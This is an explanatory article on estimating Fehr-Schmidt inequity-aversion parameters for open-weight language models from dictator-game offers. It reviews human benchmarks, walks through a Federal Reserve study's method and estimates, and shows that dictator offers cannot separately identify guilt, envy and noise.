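# Measuring other-regarding preferences in language models with dictator games and the Fehr-Schmidt model

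## The dictator game and the Fehr-Schmidt model of inequity aversion

The dictator game is an experiment in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say in the outcome. Economists use it to study other-regarding preferences, which depend on what other people receive as well as on one's own payoff. A dictator who cared only about their own payoff would keep all the money, so any gift needs another explanation. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gives the most influential one, which is that the dictator likes money but dislikes inequality. Its model uses one number for how much a person dislikes having less than the other player and a second for how much they dislike having more.

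Researchers have recently given large language models the same task, asking them to divide a pot of money and then estimating which values of the two numbers in the Fehr-Schmidt model best explain their offers. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used this method and concluded that most of the language models they fitted were more averse to inequality than people usually are. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the game, the formula that uses the two numbers, and the values typically found for people.

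### Dictators and proposers

The dictator game is based on an older experiment, the ultimatum game. In both, one player makes an offer, which is the share p of a pot that goes to the other player. With a pot of $10, an offer of 0.3 is worth $3. In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes the offer and the responder can refuse it, which leaves both players with nothing.

In the ultimatum game studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, roughly 60 to 80 percent of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5 of the total, and only 3 percent were below 0.2. Responders frequently refused the low offers. If proposers cared only about money and expected responders to do the same, they would make the smallest possible offer, because a responder who turns down one dollar loses a dollar.

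Those offers do not show that proposers are kind, because a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused also has good reason to offer a lot. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 60 percent of responders would accept a quarter of the pot and 90 percent would accept a third. A selfish proposer who offers $2.50 out of $10 keeps $7.50 if the responder accepts, and so earns $4.50 on average. Offering a third leaves the proposer only $6.67 if the responder accepts, but earns $6.00 on average. The selfish proposer therefore offers a third, and an observer who sees only the offer cannot tell whether it came from this calculation or from generosity.

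In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the division, so fear of rejection is not a motive for giving. A gift in this game is therefore better evidence of concern for the recipient than an offer in the ultimatum game. The evidence is still imperfect, because dictators may have other motives, such as wanting to look decent in front of the experimenter. When Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ensured that even the experimenter could not tell which dictator had given what, noticeably more dictators kept everything.

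### How much people give

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which covers 20,813 observations, remains the standard reference for human behaviour in the dictator game. On average, dictators gave about 28 percent of the pot. About 36 percent gave nothing and about 17 percent gave exactly half, so rather few gave close to the average.

Results differ between experiments. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which around 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and the remaining 60 percent gave something in between. In another, by Andreoni and Miller, about 40 percent gave nothing, about 40 percent gave half, and only about 20 percent gave something in between. Almost nobody in either experiment gave more than half.

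Engel's results have mostly held up. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one reanalysis, in which Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found the meta-analysis robust with one exception. Some experiments let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel had reported no statistically significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann found one. The original experiments with a taking option had already found that dictators became less generous when they could take. This complicates inferring a fixed trait from the size of a gift, because how much dictators give can change when they are offered options whose absence few would have noticed.

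None of this supports the assumption that dictators are purely selfish. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) reviewed the wider evidence from laboratory and field and concluded that a large majority of people have other-regarding preferences of some kind.

### The formula

For two players, Fehr and Schmidt write a player's utility as follows:

U = own payoff − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0)

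The expression max(other − own, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, and it equals zero when the player is level or ahead. The last term uses max(own − other, 0), the amount by which the player is ahead, so at most one of the two penalties is nonzero. A player with β = 0.25 who gets $8 while the other gets $2 is $6 ahead, so the utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. If the player has α = 0.5 and gets $2 while the other gets $8, the utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.

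Economists often call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter, though the formula doesn't assume either emotion. Each parameter is the number of dollars of one's own payoff that counts as much as a one-dollar difference between the players' payoffs.

Fehr and Schmidt restrict the parameters in two ways, β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1, and they give reasons for both.

The condition β ≤ α means that being a dollar behind hurts at least as much as being a dollar ahead. Fehr and Schmidt support this condition with a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank pairs of payoffs. The subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person. Many also disliked earning more, though less strongly.

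The lower limit, β ≥ 0, excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such people exist but leave them out because including them would hardly change the predictions for the games in their paper.

The upper limit, β < 1, excludes people who would throw away money just to reduce their lead. Throwing away a dollar costs the player a dollar and shrinks the lead by a dollar, which is worth β dollars to them. A player with β of 1 or more would be willing to do this, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

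α has no comparable upper limit. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25, and people who refuse fairly good offers in the ultimatum game behave about that harshly.

### A $10 dictator game

Suppose a dictator with this utility function has $10 to divide and starts from an offer of nothing. Giving away one dollar costs the dictator a dollar, but it also shrinks the dictator's lead by two dollars, because the dictator has one less and the recipient has one more. The smaller lead adds 2β to the dictator's utility, so giving the dollar away raises utility overall if 2β is greater than 1, that is, if β is greater than 1/2.

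The same comparison holds for each dollar up to the fifth, because the formula is linear over that range. A dictator who wants to give the first dollar therefore wants to give all five, and one who does not want to give the first gives nothing. Past the fifth dollar, the dictator has less than the recipient. Each further dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and widens a gap the dictator dislikes, so no dictator who meets Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions gives more than five dollars.

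The utilities for four possible gifts show the pattern. The last column assumes α = 0.5.

| Guilt parameter | Give $0 | Give $2 | Give $5 | Give $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| β = 0.6 | 4 | 4.4 | 5 | 1 |

A dictator with β = 0.25 does best by giving nothing, and one with β = 0.6 does best by giving half. At exactly β = 0.5, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts from $0 to $5, so the formula does not predict a single gift.

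The envy parameter α does not affect the dictator's choice. Setting α to 0 would raise the last column from 1 to 3, and setting it to 4 would lower it to −13, but an even split is worth 5 whatever α is. The dictator never gives enough for α to matter, which limits what we can learn about α from dictators' offers.

### What values people have

Fehr and Schmidt chose a small set of parameter values to reproduce published results from the ultimatum game, rather than estimating them statistically. They took α from the responders and β from the proposers. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing gives zero, so the responder should refuse any share below α/(1 + 2α). Someone who demands at least a third of the pot must have an α of 1, and someone who demands at least 44 percent must have an α of 4. For β, they calculated the best offer for each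 kind of proposer and matched the results to the offers that proposers had made.

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) gathered 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles and computed averages weighted toward the more precise ones.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, assumed shares of people | 0 (30%), 0.5 (30%), 1 (30%), 4 (10%) | 0 (30%), 0.25 (30%), 0.6 (40%) |
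| Average implied by those shares | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, average | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| 95% interval for that average | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.266 to 0.396 |

The two sources give nearly the same average for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt's average for envy is almost twice as high, largely because they assign a value of 4 to 10 percent of people. The meta-analysis's averages have also varied. An earlier version, which Nunnari and Pozzi circulated in July 2022, gave 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt. In the later version, correcting for possible publication bias lowers envy to 0.340 and raises guilt to 0.400, which reverses their order.

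These estimates give little support to the restriction β ≤ α. Among the studies that estimated both parameters, α exceeded β only about 40 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the estimates of α were zero or negative, as were 21 of the 144 estimates of β. Estimates of α were higher in games where players respond to each other than in decisions made alone, while estimates of β were lower. A researcher who wants a human benchmark for a dictator game should therefore check what kind of task it came from.

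Using an average β can also mislead. With a β of 0.331, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts a gift of zero in the $10 dictator game, although real dictators give away 28 percent of the pot on average. The prediction fails because people differ. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6 and would give half, while the other 60 percent would give nothing, so the average gift would be 20 percent of the pot. A fitted β of 0.55 for a single language model would be well above the human average, yet it would imply giving half the pot, as 40 percent of people would in that distribution.

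### From one best offer to a spread of offers

Even with this distribution, the formula predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but 60 percent of dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues did neither. Fehr and Schmidt state that the data refute the prediction. They propose letting the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the lead. If the penalty were 0.05 times the square of the lead, for example, a dictator with $10 would give $2.50, because each additional cent given would reduce the penalty by less than a cent.

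Researchers who fit the formula to data usually keep the straight lines and add randomness. Fehr and Schmidt had mentioned this possibility in a footnote about a different game and left it for later work. Cook and colleagues use a standard version, a random utility model. They write the utility of an offer as

u(p) = v(p) + λε

where v(p) is the Fehr-Schmidt utility of offering the share p, measured as a fraction of the pot. The term ε is a random draw, a fresh one for each possible offer, from a bell-like but lopsided distribution that statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. The noise parameter λ sets how much the draws matter. The agent picks whichever offer has the highest total. (Cook and colleagues use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt, so their formulas and estimates need translating before anyone compares them with the human figures above.)

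Statisticians choose the Gumbel distribution because it gives a simple formula for how often the agent will pick each offer:

probability of p = exp(v(p)/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(v(i)/λ) over all possible offers i

This is the softmax formula, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, with higher scores getting larger probabilities. Because it needs a finite list of offers, Cook and colleagues vary p in steps of a tenth.

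Without noise, an agent with β = 0.6 and α = 0.5 always offers half, though its utility is only slightly higher for offering half (0.5) than for offering nothing (0.4). If λ is 0.02, it offers half about 63 percent of the time and nothing less than 1 percent of the time. If λ is 0.1, it offers half only 25 percent of the time and nothing about 9 percent of the time, and most of its remaining offers lie in between. Agents with the same guilt parameter can therefore behave quite differently. Researchers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of α, β and λ that make the observed offers most probable. With noise in the model, α does influence offers, but only through how often the agent offers more than half.

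A language model's offers vary because the software picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could write next. The software divides these scores by a number called the temperature, turns them into probabilities, again with a softmax, and draws a token. Near a temperature of zero, the token with the highest score is drawn almost every time, so the same prompt keeps producing the same offer. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the probabilities the model computed, and higher temperatures flatten them. A researcher can therefore send the same prompt a hundred times at a temperature of 1 and get perhaps seventy offers of 0.5, twenty of 0.4 and ten of 0. These serve the same purpose as the offers from a group of dictators in a human experiment.

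Temperature and λ occupy the same position in their formulas, but the parallel is loose and can mislead in two ways. First, the researcher chooses the temperature but estimates λ. Temperature acts on tokens, including those of any reasoning the language model writes before it names a figure, while λ acts on the utilities of whole offers. Raising the temperature can therefore raise the fitted λ even if the language model is unchanged, so an estimate of λ means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Second, the spread of offers has a different source. When each person in a human experiment decides once, the spread reflects differences between people, whereas repeated draws from one language model come from a single system answering a single prompt.

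### What "preference" means here

Cook and colleagues state outright that language models do not want anything and are not sentient. They use "preference" in the sense of revealed preference, an approach in economics that goes back to Paul Samuelson. An economist who takes this approach checks whether an agent's choices are consistent enough for some utility function to account for them. If they are, the function summarizes the choices. A β of 0.6 then means that the agent chooses as if each dollar it is ahead of the other player cost it 60 cents. The estimate would be the same whether or not the agent feels anything.

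This is a weak requirement, but an agent can fail it. Suppose an agent picks an even split of $5 each when it could have had $8 and left the other player $2. Later it picks the $8 from a different list that also includes both divisions. Unless the agent is indifferent between the two, no fixed utility function over the payoffs can account for both choices. Adding noise weakens the test, because the agent may then deviate some of the time and has to be consistent only in how often it picks each option. With a large enough λ, almost any set of choices passes, so a fitted β is informative only when λ is small enough for the utilities to explain most of the agent's behavior.

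A single dictator game hardly tests whether choices are consistent, because some utility function can explain any single choice. Researchers can detect inconsistency only by changing the options, for example by varying the price of giving, which is the amount the giver must give up for the recipient to gain one dollar.

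## The Federal Reserve study of open-weight models

Cook and colleagues varied the size of the pot and the wording of their prompts, but the recipient always received one dollar for each dollar given away. Their estimates are therefore based on how language models divide money at a single price of giving.

### The models and the prompts

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models. The developers of such models publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. They left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because other researchers could not reliably reproduce results from them.

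| Developer | Model | Billions of weights | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 2024 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1 and Small 3.2 | 24 | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Phi 4 | 14 | 2024 |
| Microsoft | Phi 4 Reasoning and Reasoning Plus | 14 | 2025 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | 27 | 2025 |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 2 | 13 | 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | about 109 | 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 | 2025 |

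All ten models are now more than a year old, and most were small even by the standards of the time. Cook and colleagues ran the two Llama 4 models in only some of the exercises because they are so large.

The game came in three wordings. In the first-person version, the user is the recipient, and the model chooses what share p of a pot, such as $510, to offer the user. The other two describe a Player A and a Player B. In one, the model is told it is Player A. In the other, it has to advise Player A and is reminded that Player A wants as many points as possible.

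Every prompt ended with a request for the answer in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. The "action" field had to hold a number between 0.0 and 1.0, which Cook and colleagues took as the offer. In some prompts they also asked for a "rationale" field with the model's reasoning. They collected about 120 responses per model for each game.

### A recipient who can refuse

Unlike the recipient in an ordinary dictator game, Player B can reject the offer, but Player A then keeps the whole pot. For example, if Player A offers $3 out of $10, Player A keeps $7 if Player B accepts and all $10 if Player B rejects.

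Player A therefore never loses anything if Player B refuses, so a selfish Player A should offer zero whatever Player B is likely to do. Player B has no reason to refuse a positive offer, because even an envious Player B would only fall further behind by refusing. Cook and colleagues call this a dictator game because the incentives are the same.

However, the prompt reads like an ultimatum game until the last sentence, which reveals that rejection does not hurt the proposer. A model trained on many descriptions of ultimatum games could easily respond as if it were playing one.

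### The pie game

Cook and colleagues added the pie game to check whether the models could handle this kind of task at all. Player A divides the pot into two accounts, and Player B picks which one to take. If Player A splits $10 into $7 and $3, a selfish Player B takes the $7, leaving $3 for Player A. Player A therefore does best by putting $5 in each account. A Player A who cares about fairness would choose the same split.

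The researchers ran the pie game on the eight models other than Llama 4. In their regressions, nearly all the average answers were within about 0.05 of 0.5. Mistral Small 3.1 was furthest from 0.5, with an average near 0.6 when it advised Player A.

The models could evidently read a payoff description and return a sensible number. Whether they worked out the strategy is less clear, because a model that answered one half to every question about dividing money would also pass. The check is most informative for Gemma 3, whose answers changed with the rules, from zero in the dictator game to close to one half here. OLMo 2 answered about one half in both games.

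### What the models offered

When Cook and colleagues told each model that it was Player A, eight of the ten offered between 0.44 and 0.54 of the pot on average. People give about 0.28. Gemma 3 offered zero every time, and Llama 4 Maverick offered almost nothing.

Cook and colleagues report that both Llama 4 models tended to alternate between offers near zero and offers near one half, with Maverick more often at the low end. An average can hide this pattern. For example, a model that offers half the pot in two out of five responses and nothing in the rest averages 0.2 of the pot without ever offering that amount.

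For some models, the averages also depend heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 0.44 as Player A but almost nothing as Player A's adviser.

The rationales were mostly based on fairness and research on the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 0.4 partly by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted." Gemma 3 cited rational self-interest and wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing."

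Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game. Here, Player A doesn't need the recipient to accept, and Gemma 3's recipient was going to get nothing in either case. A model's written rationale doesn't reliably show how it chose its number, but these two suggest that the models had at least partly misread the game. If Phi 4 offered 0.4 to avoid a costly refusal, the offer was selfish, and we can learn little from it about Phi 4's aversion to inequality.

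Cook and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the rationales suggest both prior knowledge and preferences influence the answers, and say they don't try to separate the two. They also warn that training models to please users may push answers toward whatever looks fair.

### From offers to parameters

The estimation starts from the Fehr-Schmidt formula with payoffs measured as shares of the pot. Player A keeps 1 − p and Player B gets p, so Player A's lead is 1 − 2p. With the paper's two letters exchanged, so that β is again guilt and α is envy, the utility of an offer is

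v(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

The formula assumes that Player B accepts every offer. Cook and colleagues make this assumption to keep the illustration clear, but it means that the formula counts any generosity caused by a mistaken fear of refusal as guilt.

They then add the Gumbel noise and use the softmax formula, both described earlier, to get a probability for each offer in tenths of the pot. (The paper prints u(p) in this formula where it should have v(p), apparently by mistake, since u already contains the noise.)

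Phi 4, for example, has fitted values of β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. Offering half is worth 0.5. Offering 0.4 leaves Player A with 0.6 of the pot and a lead of 0.2, so it is worth 0.6 − 1.48 × 0.2, or about 0.30. Offering nothing is worth 1 − 1.48, or −0.48. Dividing by λ and applying the softmax gives a predicted probability of 42 percent for offering half the pot, 22 percent for offering 0.4 of it, and 2 percent for offering nothing.

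The likelihood of a set of responses is the product of these probabilities. For three offers of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.22, or about 0.04. For an agent with the same λ but no aversion to inequality, the likelihood would be about 0.00026, so Phi 4's parameters make the offers roughly 150 times as likely. The published estimates are the parameter values that maximize this product over all the responses.

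Cook and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how precise their estimates are. They draw a new sample from the responses, allowing repeats, and fit the model again. They do this many times and use the spread of the resulting estimates as the standard error.

### The estimates

Cook and colleagues publish the estimates as natural logarithms, which the table below converts to ordinary numbers. The second column gives the average offer that their regression implies for a model told that it is Player A and not asked for a rationale. This calculation omits the pot's coefficient, which rounds to zero.

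| Model | Average offer | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.54 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.45 | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.51 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.47 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.44 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.44 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
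| Phi 4 | 0.45 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | none | none | none |

Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied. Cook and colleagues infer only that its guilt parameter must be very low.

The precision of the guilt estimates varies widely between models. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 3.4 to 4.0 for OLMo 2 and about 0.4 to 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so the Scout estimate is almost uninformative. The paper's text describes Scout as the model with the strongest aversion to being ahead, but its table gives OLMo 2 a higher value.

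OLMo 2's guilt parameter, β, is two and a half times Phi 4's, even though both models offer about half. Without noise they would behave identically, since any β above 1/2 leads to an even split. The estimates differ because the models' offers scatter differently around one half. OLMo 2's parameters imply offers above one half 37 percent of the time and below it 11 percent of the time, while Phi 4's imply 12 percent above and 46 percent below. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, strong guilt explains OLMo 2's rare low offers, and weak envy explains its frequent high ones.

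The formula fits Llama 4 Maverick poorly. The fitted parameters imply that zero is the most common offer, that larger offers become gradually rarer up to one half, and that about 44 percent of offers lie between 0.2 and 0.4. But a model that alternates between zero and one half makes few offers in that range. No values of α, β and λ can produce peaks at both ends, because the utility is a straight line between them.

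Cook and colleagues also don't state which of the 120 responses they used for each row. They write that their experiment puts the model in the role of Player A, which suggests that they left out the adviser prompt. Mistral Small 3.1's parameters imply an average offer of 0.43, so they cannot describe its answers as an adviser, which averaged close to zero. Because this model is so sensitive to wording, a different selection of responses would give a different β.

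### The case for stable preferences

Cook and colleagues argue that the offers reveal consistent preferences that the Fehr-Schmidt model explains well. They call the preferences consistent because the offers did not change meaningfully with the size of the pot. They consider the Fehr-Schmidt model a good explanation because λ is small, which means that noise is not the main explanation for the offers. They also find that every language model they could fit, except Llama 4 Maverick, is notably more averse to inequality than people are. They don't claim that these preferences are fixed, and much of the paper concerns ways of shifting them.

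λ is small or large only relative to the differences in utility between offers. Phi 4's λ is 0.31, while the difference in utility between offering 0.5 and offering 0.4 is only 0.20. The fitted model therefore predicts that Phi 4 will choose the offer with the highest utility, one half, less than half the time. That is still far more often than the 9 percent expected from random choice, so the utilities explain some of Phi 4's behavior, but the noise is considerable. This comparison may matter less than it seems, because dictator offers might not be enough to estimate λ separately from the other two parameters.

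Later in the paper, Cook and colleagues write that the flexibility of the Fehr-Schmidt model made it "possible to rationalize essentially any observed behavior" in the dictator game, which further weakens the argument from good fit. They are contrasting the game with their second task, a job search in which the language model receives an unemployment benefit and, each day, a wage offer that it can accept permanently or turn down.

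A model can fail the job-search task, because no level of patience justifies taking a job that pays less than the benefit, and a consistent agent should accept offers above some wage and refuse those below it. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost every offer, and Cook and colleagues concluded that essentially none of its behavior could be rationalized. Yet its dictator-game estimates are unremarkable, with a guilt parameter of 1.81 and a small standard error. If almost any set of dictator-game offers would have yielded an estimate, getting one is not evidence that the model has a stable preference.

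### The comparison with people

Cook and colleagues take their human benchmark from the July 2022 version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*. They give its averages as ln(α) = −0.86 and ln(β) = −0.71, which correspond to α = 0.42 and β = 0.49.

These figures appear to contain a mistake. Cook and colleagues use α for guilt, but their value of 0.42 is close to the meta-analysis's average for envy (0.426), not guilt (0.290). They seem to have copied the meta-analysis's α, which stands for envy, without allowing for the difference in notation. Their other figure, 0.49, matches neither average.

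Correcting the benchmark strengthens the study's claim about guilt. Phi 4's guilt parameter is 3.5 times the study's original benchmark and 5.1 times the correct one. Llama 4 Maverick remains the exception, with a guilt parameter below the human average, although its envy parameter is the highest of all.

The way they report their results may also exaggerate the gap. Their table suggests that they fitted the parameters in logs as well as reporting them that way. If so, no model could have received a zero or negative estimate for guilt or envy, because only positive numbers have logarithms. The human averages include many such estimates, which pull them down. Human subjects also almost always played for real money, whereas the dollars in the prompts were hypothetical.

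The guilt estimates are high enough to be a reason for caution. Eight of the nine language models have values above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit excludes. None of the 85 human estimates in that version of the meta-analysis exceeded 0.80.

Taken literally, the fitted values imply that some models would rather destroy money than split it unequally. With Phi 4's β of 1.48, keeping $8 and giving $2 has a utility of 8 − 1.48 × 6, or about −0.9, so the model should prefer that both players get nothing, which has a utility of zero. OLMo 2 should prefer to destroy the whole $10 rather than keep $6 and give $4. Cook and colleagues never offered a model the chance to destroy money, so these predictions are untested. The large values seem more likely to reflect how reliably the models answered close to one half, for whatever reason, than a dislike of inequality stronger than any found in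 the human studies.

### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have published estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's α and β for a language model released in 2026. Related work has measured other things, such as risk aversion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates it from choices between investment portfolios and finds it in all six models tested.

The closest equivalent is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which studies three recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Its utility function puts the same weight on the gap between the players' payoffs whichever player is ahead, and a separate altruism parameter sets how much the other player's payoff counts. The function also includes a term for environmental outcomes, which is irrelevant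 to a simple division of money.

For two players and money alone, this function is the Fehr-Schmidt formula in another form. Let a be the altruism parameter and r the weight on the gap relative to the weight on money. The utility is then

(1 − a) · own + a · other − r · |own − other|

Each dollar of difference in payoffs reduces the player's utility by r + a when the player is ahead (the guilt parameter) and by r − a when the player is behind (the envy parameter). With r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, guilt is 0.4 and envy is 0.2. Because a cannot be negative, guilt can never be lower than envy, which reverses Fehr and Schmidt's restriction that guilt cannot exceed envy.

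Abels and colleagues fitted these weights to fifteen choice tasks, including several in which the model divides money between itself and another person. They separately fitted the weights to three games, played over up to five rounds with a scripted partner, in which players contribute to a shared good, try to avert a shared loss, or draw on a common resource. The weights from the choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, although weights fitted to one game had some predictive power in the others. This gives reason to doubt that a guilt parameter estimated from a simple division of money would predict how a language model treats others when their choices also affect the result.

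## What dictator offers can and cannot reveal about the parameters

Cook and colleagues report fitted values of guilt, envy and noise for each language model. Dictator offers can determine only two quantities, so many different combinations of the three values fit the same offers equally well. This follows by simple algebra from the likelihood they published, though the result is not in their paper.

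### Two rates and three parameters

An even split gives the dictator a utility of 1/2 whatever the parameters are, because neither player is ahead. If the dictator offers d less than half, where d is a share of the pot, they keep d more than in an even split but are 2d ahead of the recipient, which lowers their utility by 2βd. Their utility is therefore (2β − 1)d lower than in an even split. If they offer d more than half, they keep d less and are 2d behind, so their utility is (1 + 2α)d lower than in an even split.

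The softmax formula divides these differences by λ and takes exponentials:

probability of 1/2 − d = probability of 1/2 × exp(−d × (2β − 1)/λ)

probability of 1/2 + d = probability of 1/2 × exp(−d × (1 + 2α)/λ)

The parameters α, β and λ affect the offer probabilities only through two rates. The lower rate, (2β − 1)/λ, is how fast the probability falls as offers drop below one half, and the upper rate, (1 + 2α)/λ, is how fast it falls as offers rise above one half. At a rate of 10, each step of a tenth of the pot divides the probability by about 2.7. The two rates together determine the probability of every possible offer, because the probabilities must add up to one.

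Two rates cannot fix three parameters. For any pair of rates, a researcher can pick a value of λ and solve for the other two parameters:

β = (1 + λ × lower rate) / 2

α = (λ × upper rate − 1) / 2

Every λ chosen this way gives exactly the same probabilities, so with a million responses we could estimate the two rates very precisely and still not determine λ. If we require α to be nonnegative, we learn only that λ is at least 1 divided by the upper rate.

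The problem comes from the game, in which each dollar a dictator gives away while ahead costs them one dollar and shrinks their lead by two. The offers show only the net effect of these two changes, relative to the noise. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to vary the ratio between the two changes, for example by changing the price of giving. Dictator offers at a single price can't separate the randomness in a model's choices from its preferences, although Cook and colleagues write that their approach does so.

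### Three versions of OLMo 2

OLMo 2 has the highest published guilt parameter, 3.68. The first row below gives its published parameters, and the other two rows come from choosing a smaller λ and solving for β and α.

| Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) | Lower rate | Upper rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.374 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| 2.09 | 0.30 | 0.187 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0.117 | 17.1 | 8.5 |

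All three versions of OLMo 2 in the table offer half the pot about 51 percent of the time, 0.6 of it about 22 percent of the time, and 0.4 of it about 9 percent of the time. Their predicted probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and only because of rounding. But their preferences are quite different. In the first row, OLMo 2 would give up $3.68 to reduce its lead over the other player by a dollar, and it also dislikes being behind. In the last row, it would give up only $1.50 and doesn't mind being behind.

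Values of 2.09 and 1.50 fit the offers just as well as the published estimate of 3.68, but both fall outside the range implied by its standard error. Cook and colleagues do not say how they determined the third parameter, so readers cannot tell why the estimate is 3.68 rather than one of the other values.

The example also shows that a small λ is not evidence of a good fit. OLMo 2's λ could be 0.117, the published 0.374, or even 3.74 (with a guilt parameter of about 32 and an envy parameter of about 15.5), and the predictions and fit would be the same. To judge the fit, a researcher has to compare the predicted probabilities with how often the model made each offer.

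### Offers that never vary

If a language model always makes the same offer, all we can learn about β is whether it is above or below 1/2.

Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, as any noiseless agent with β below 1/2 would. The offers don't narrow β further, and they are compatible with any non-negative envy parameter.

Gemma 3's offers are not enough to support Cook and colleagues' inference that its guilt parameter must be very low. Gemma 3 could have a guilt parameter of 0.45, higher than the human average of 0.331, and still keep the whole pot every time.

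Adding noise doesn't produce an estimate when every offer is zero. An agent with β = 0 and λ = 0.01 offers zero more than 99.99 percent of the time, and so does one with β = 0.4 and λ = 0.002. Making λ smaller brings the probability closer to 100 percent, so the likelihood keeps rising and never reaches a maximum.

If a model always offers half, we can conclude that its β is above 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt's guiltiest type of person, with a β of 0.6, would always offer half, and so would an agent with a β of 6. Again, α could take any value from zero upward, and the likelihood has no maximum.

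Models that nearly always offer half can get very large estimates of the guilt parameter. Suppose a researcher fixes λ at 0.3 and a model's other offers are spread evenly above and below one half. The fitted guilt parameter is about 2.1 if the model offers half 50 percent of the time, and about 4.9 if it offers half 90 percent of the time. The estimate rises because the offers are more consistent, even though they are no more generous on average.

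### Guilt parameters above 1

Eight of the nine fitted models have a guilt parameter above 1. An agent with such a parameter would rather have both players get $5 than get $10 itself while the other player gets $5. This preference is odd enough that we should check whether a guilt parameter of 1 or less could also explain the offers.

Dictator offers mostly don't reveal the parameters. The table below gives the two rates for each of the eight models, calculated from the published parameters. The last two columns show what the guilt parameter would be if the envy parameter were zero or equal to the human average of 0.467. The predicted offers in each row are the same whichever envy value is used.

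| Model | Lower rate | Upper rate | Published guilt | Guilt if envy is 0 | Guilt if envy is 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.5 | 22.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 9.2 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 6.8 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
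| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7.0 | 17.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Phi 4 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

For seven of the eight models, a guilt parameter below 1 fits the offers exactly as well as the published one. The offers can't distinguish the two values because the dictator game never gives a model the choice between $5 each and $10 for itself with $5 for the other player.

OLMo 2 is the exception because it gives away most of the pot more often than it keeps most of it. For an agent with no envy, offering 0.6 of the pot is worth 0.4, and offering 0.4 is worth 0.6 − 0.2β, where β is the guilt parameter. The agent will choose 0.6 more often than 0.4 only if β is greater than 1, and any envy would raise the β it needs. The formula can therefore account for OLMo 2's offers only with a guilt parameter above 1 or an envy parameter below zero.

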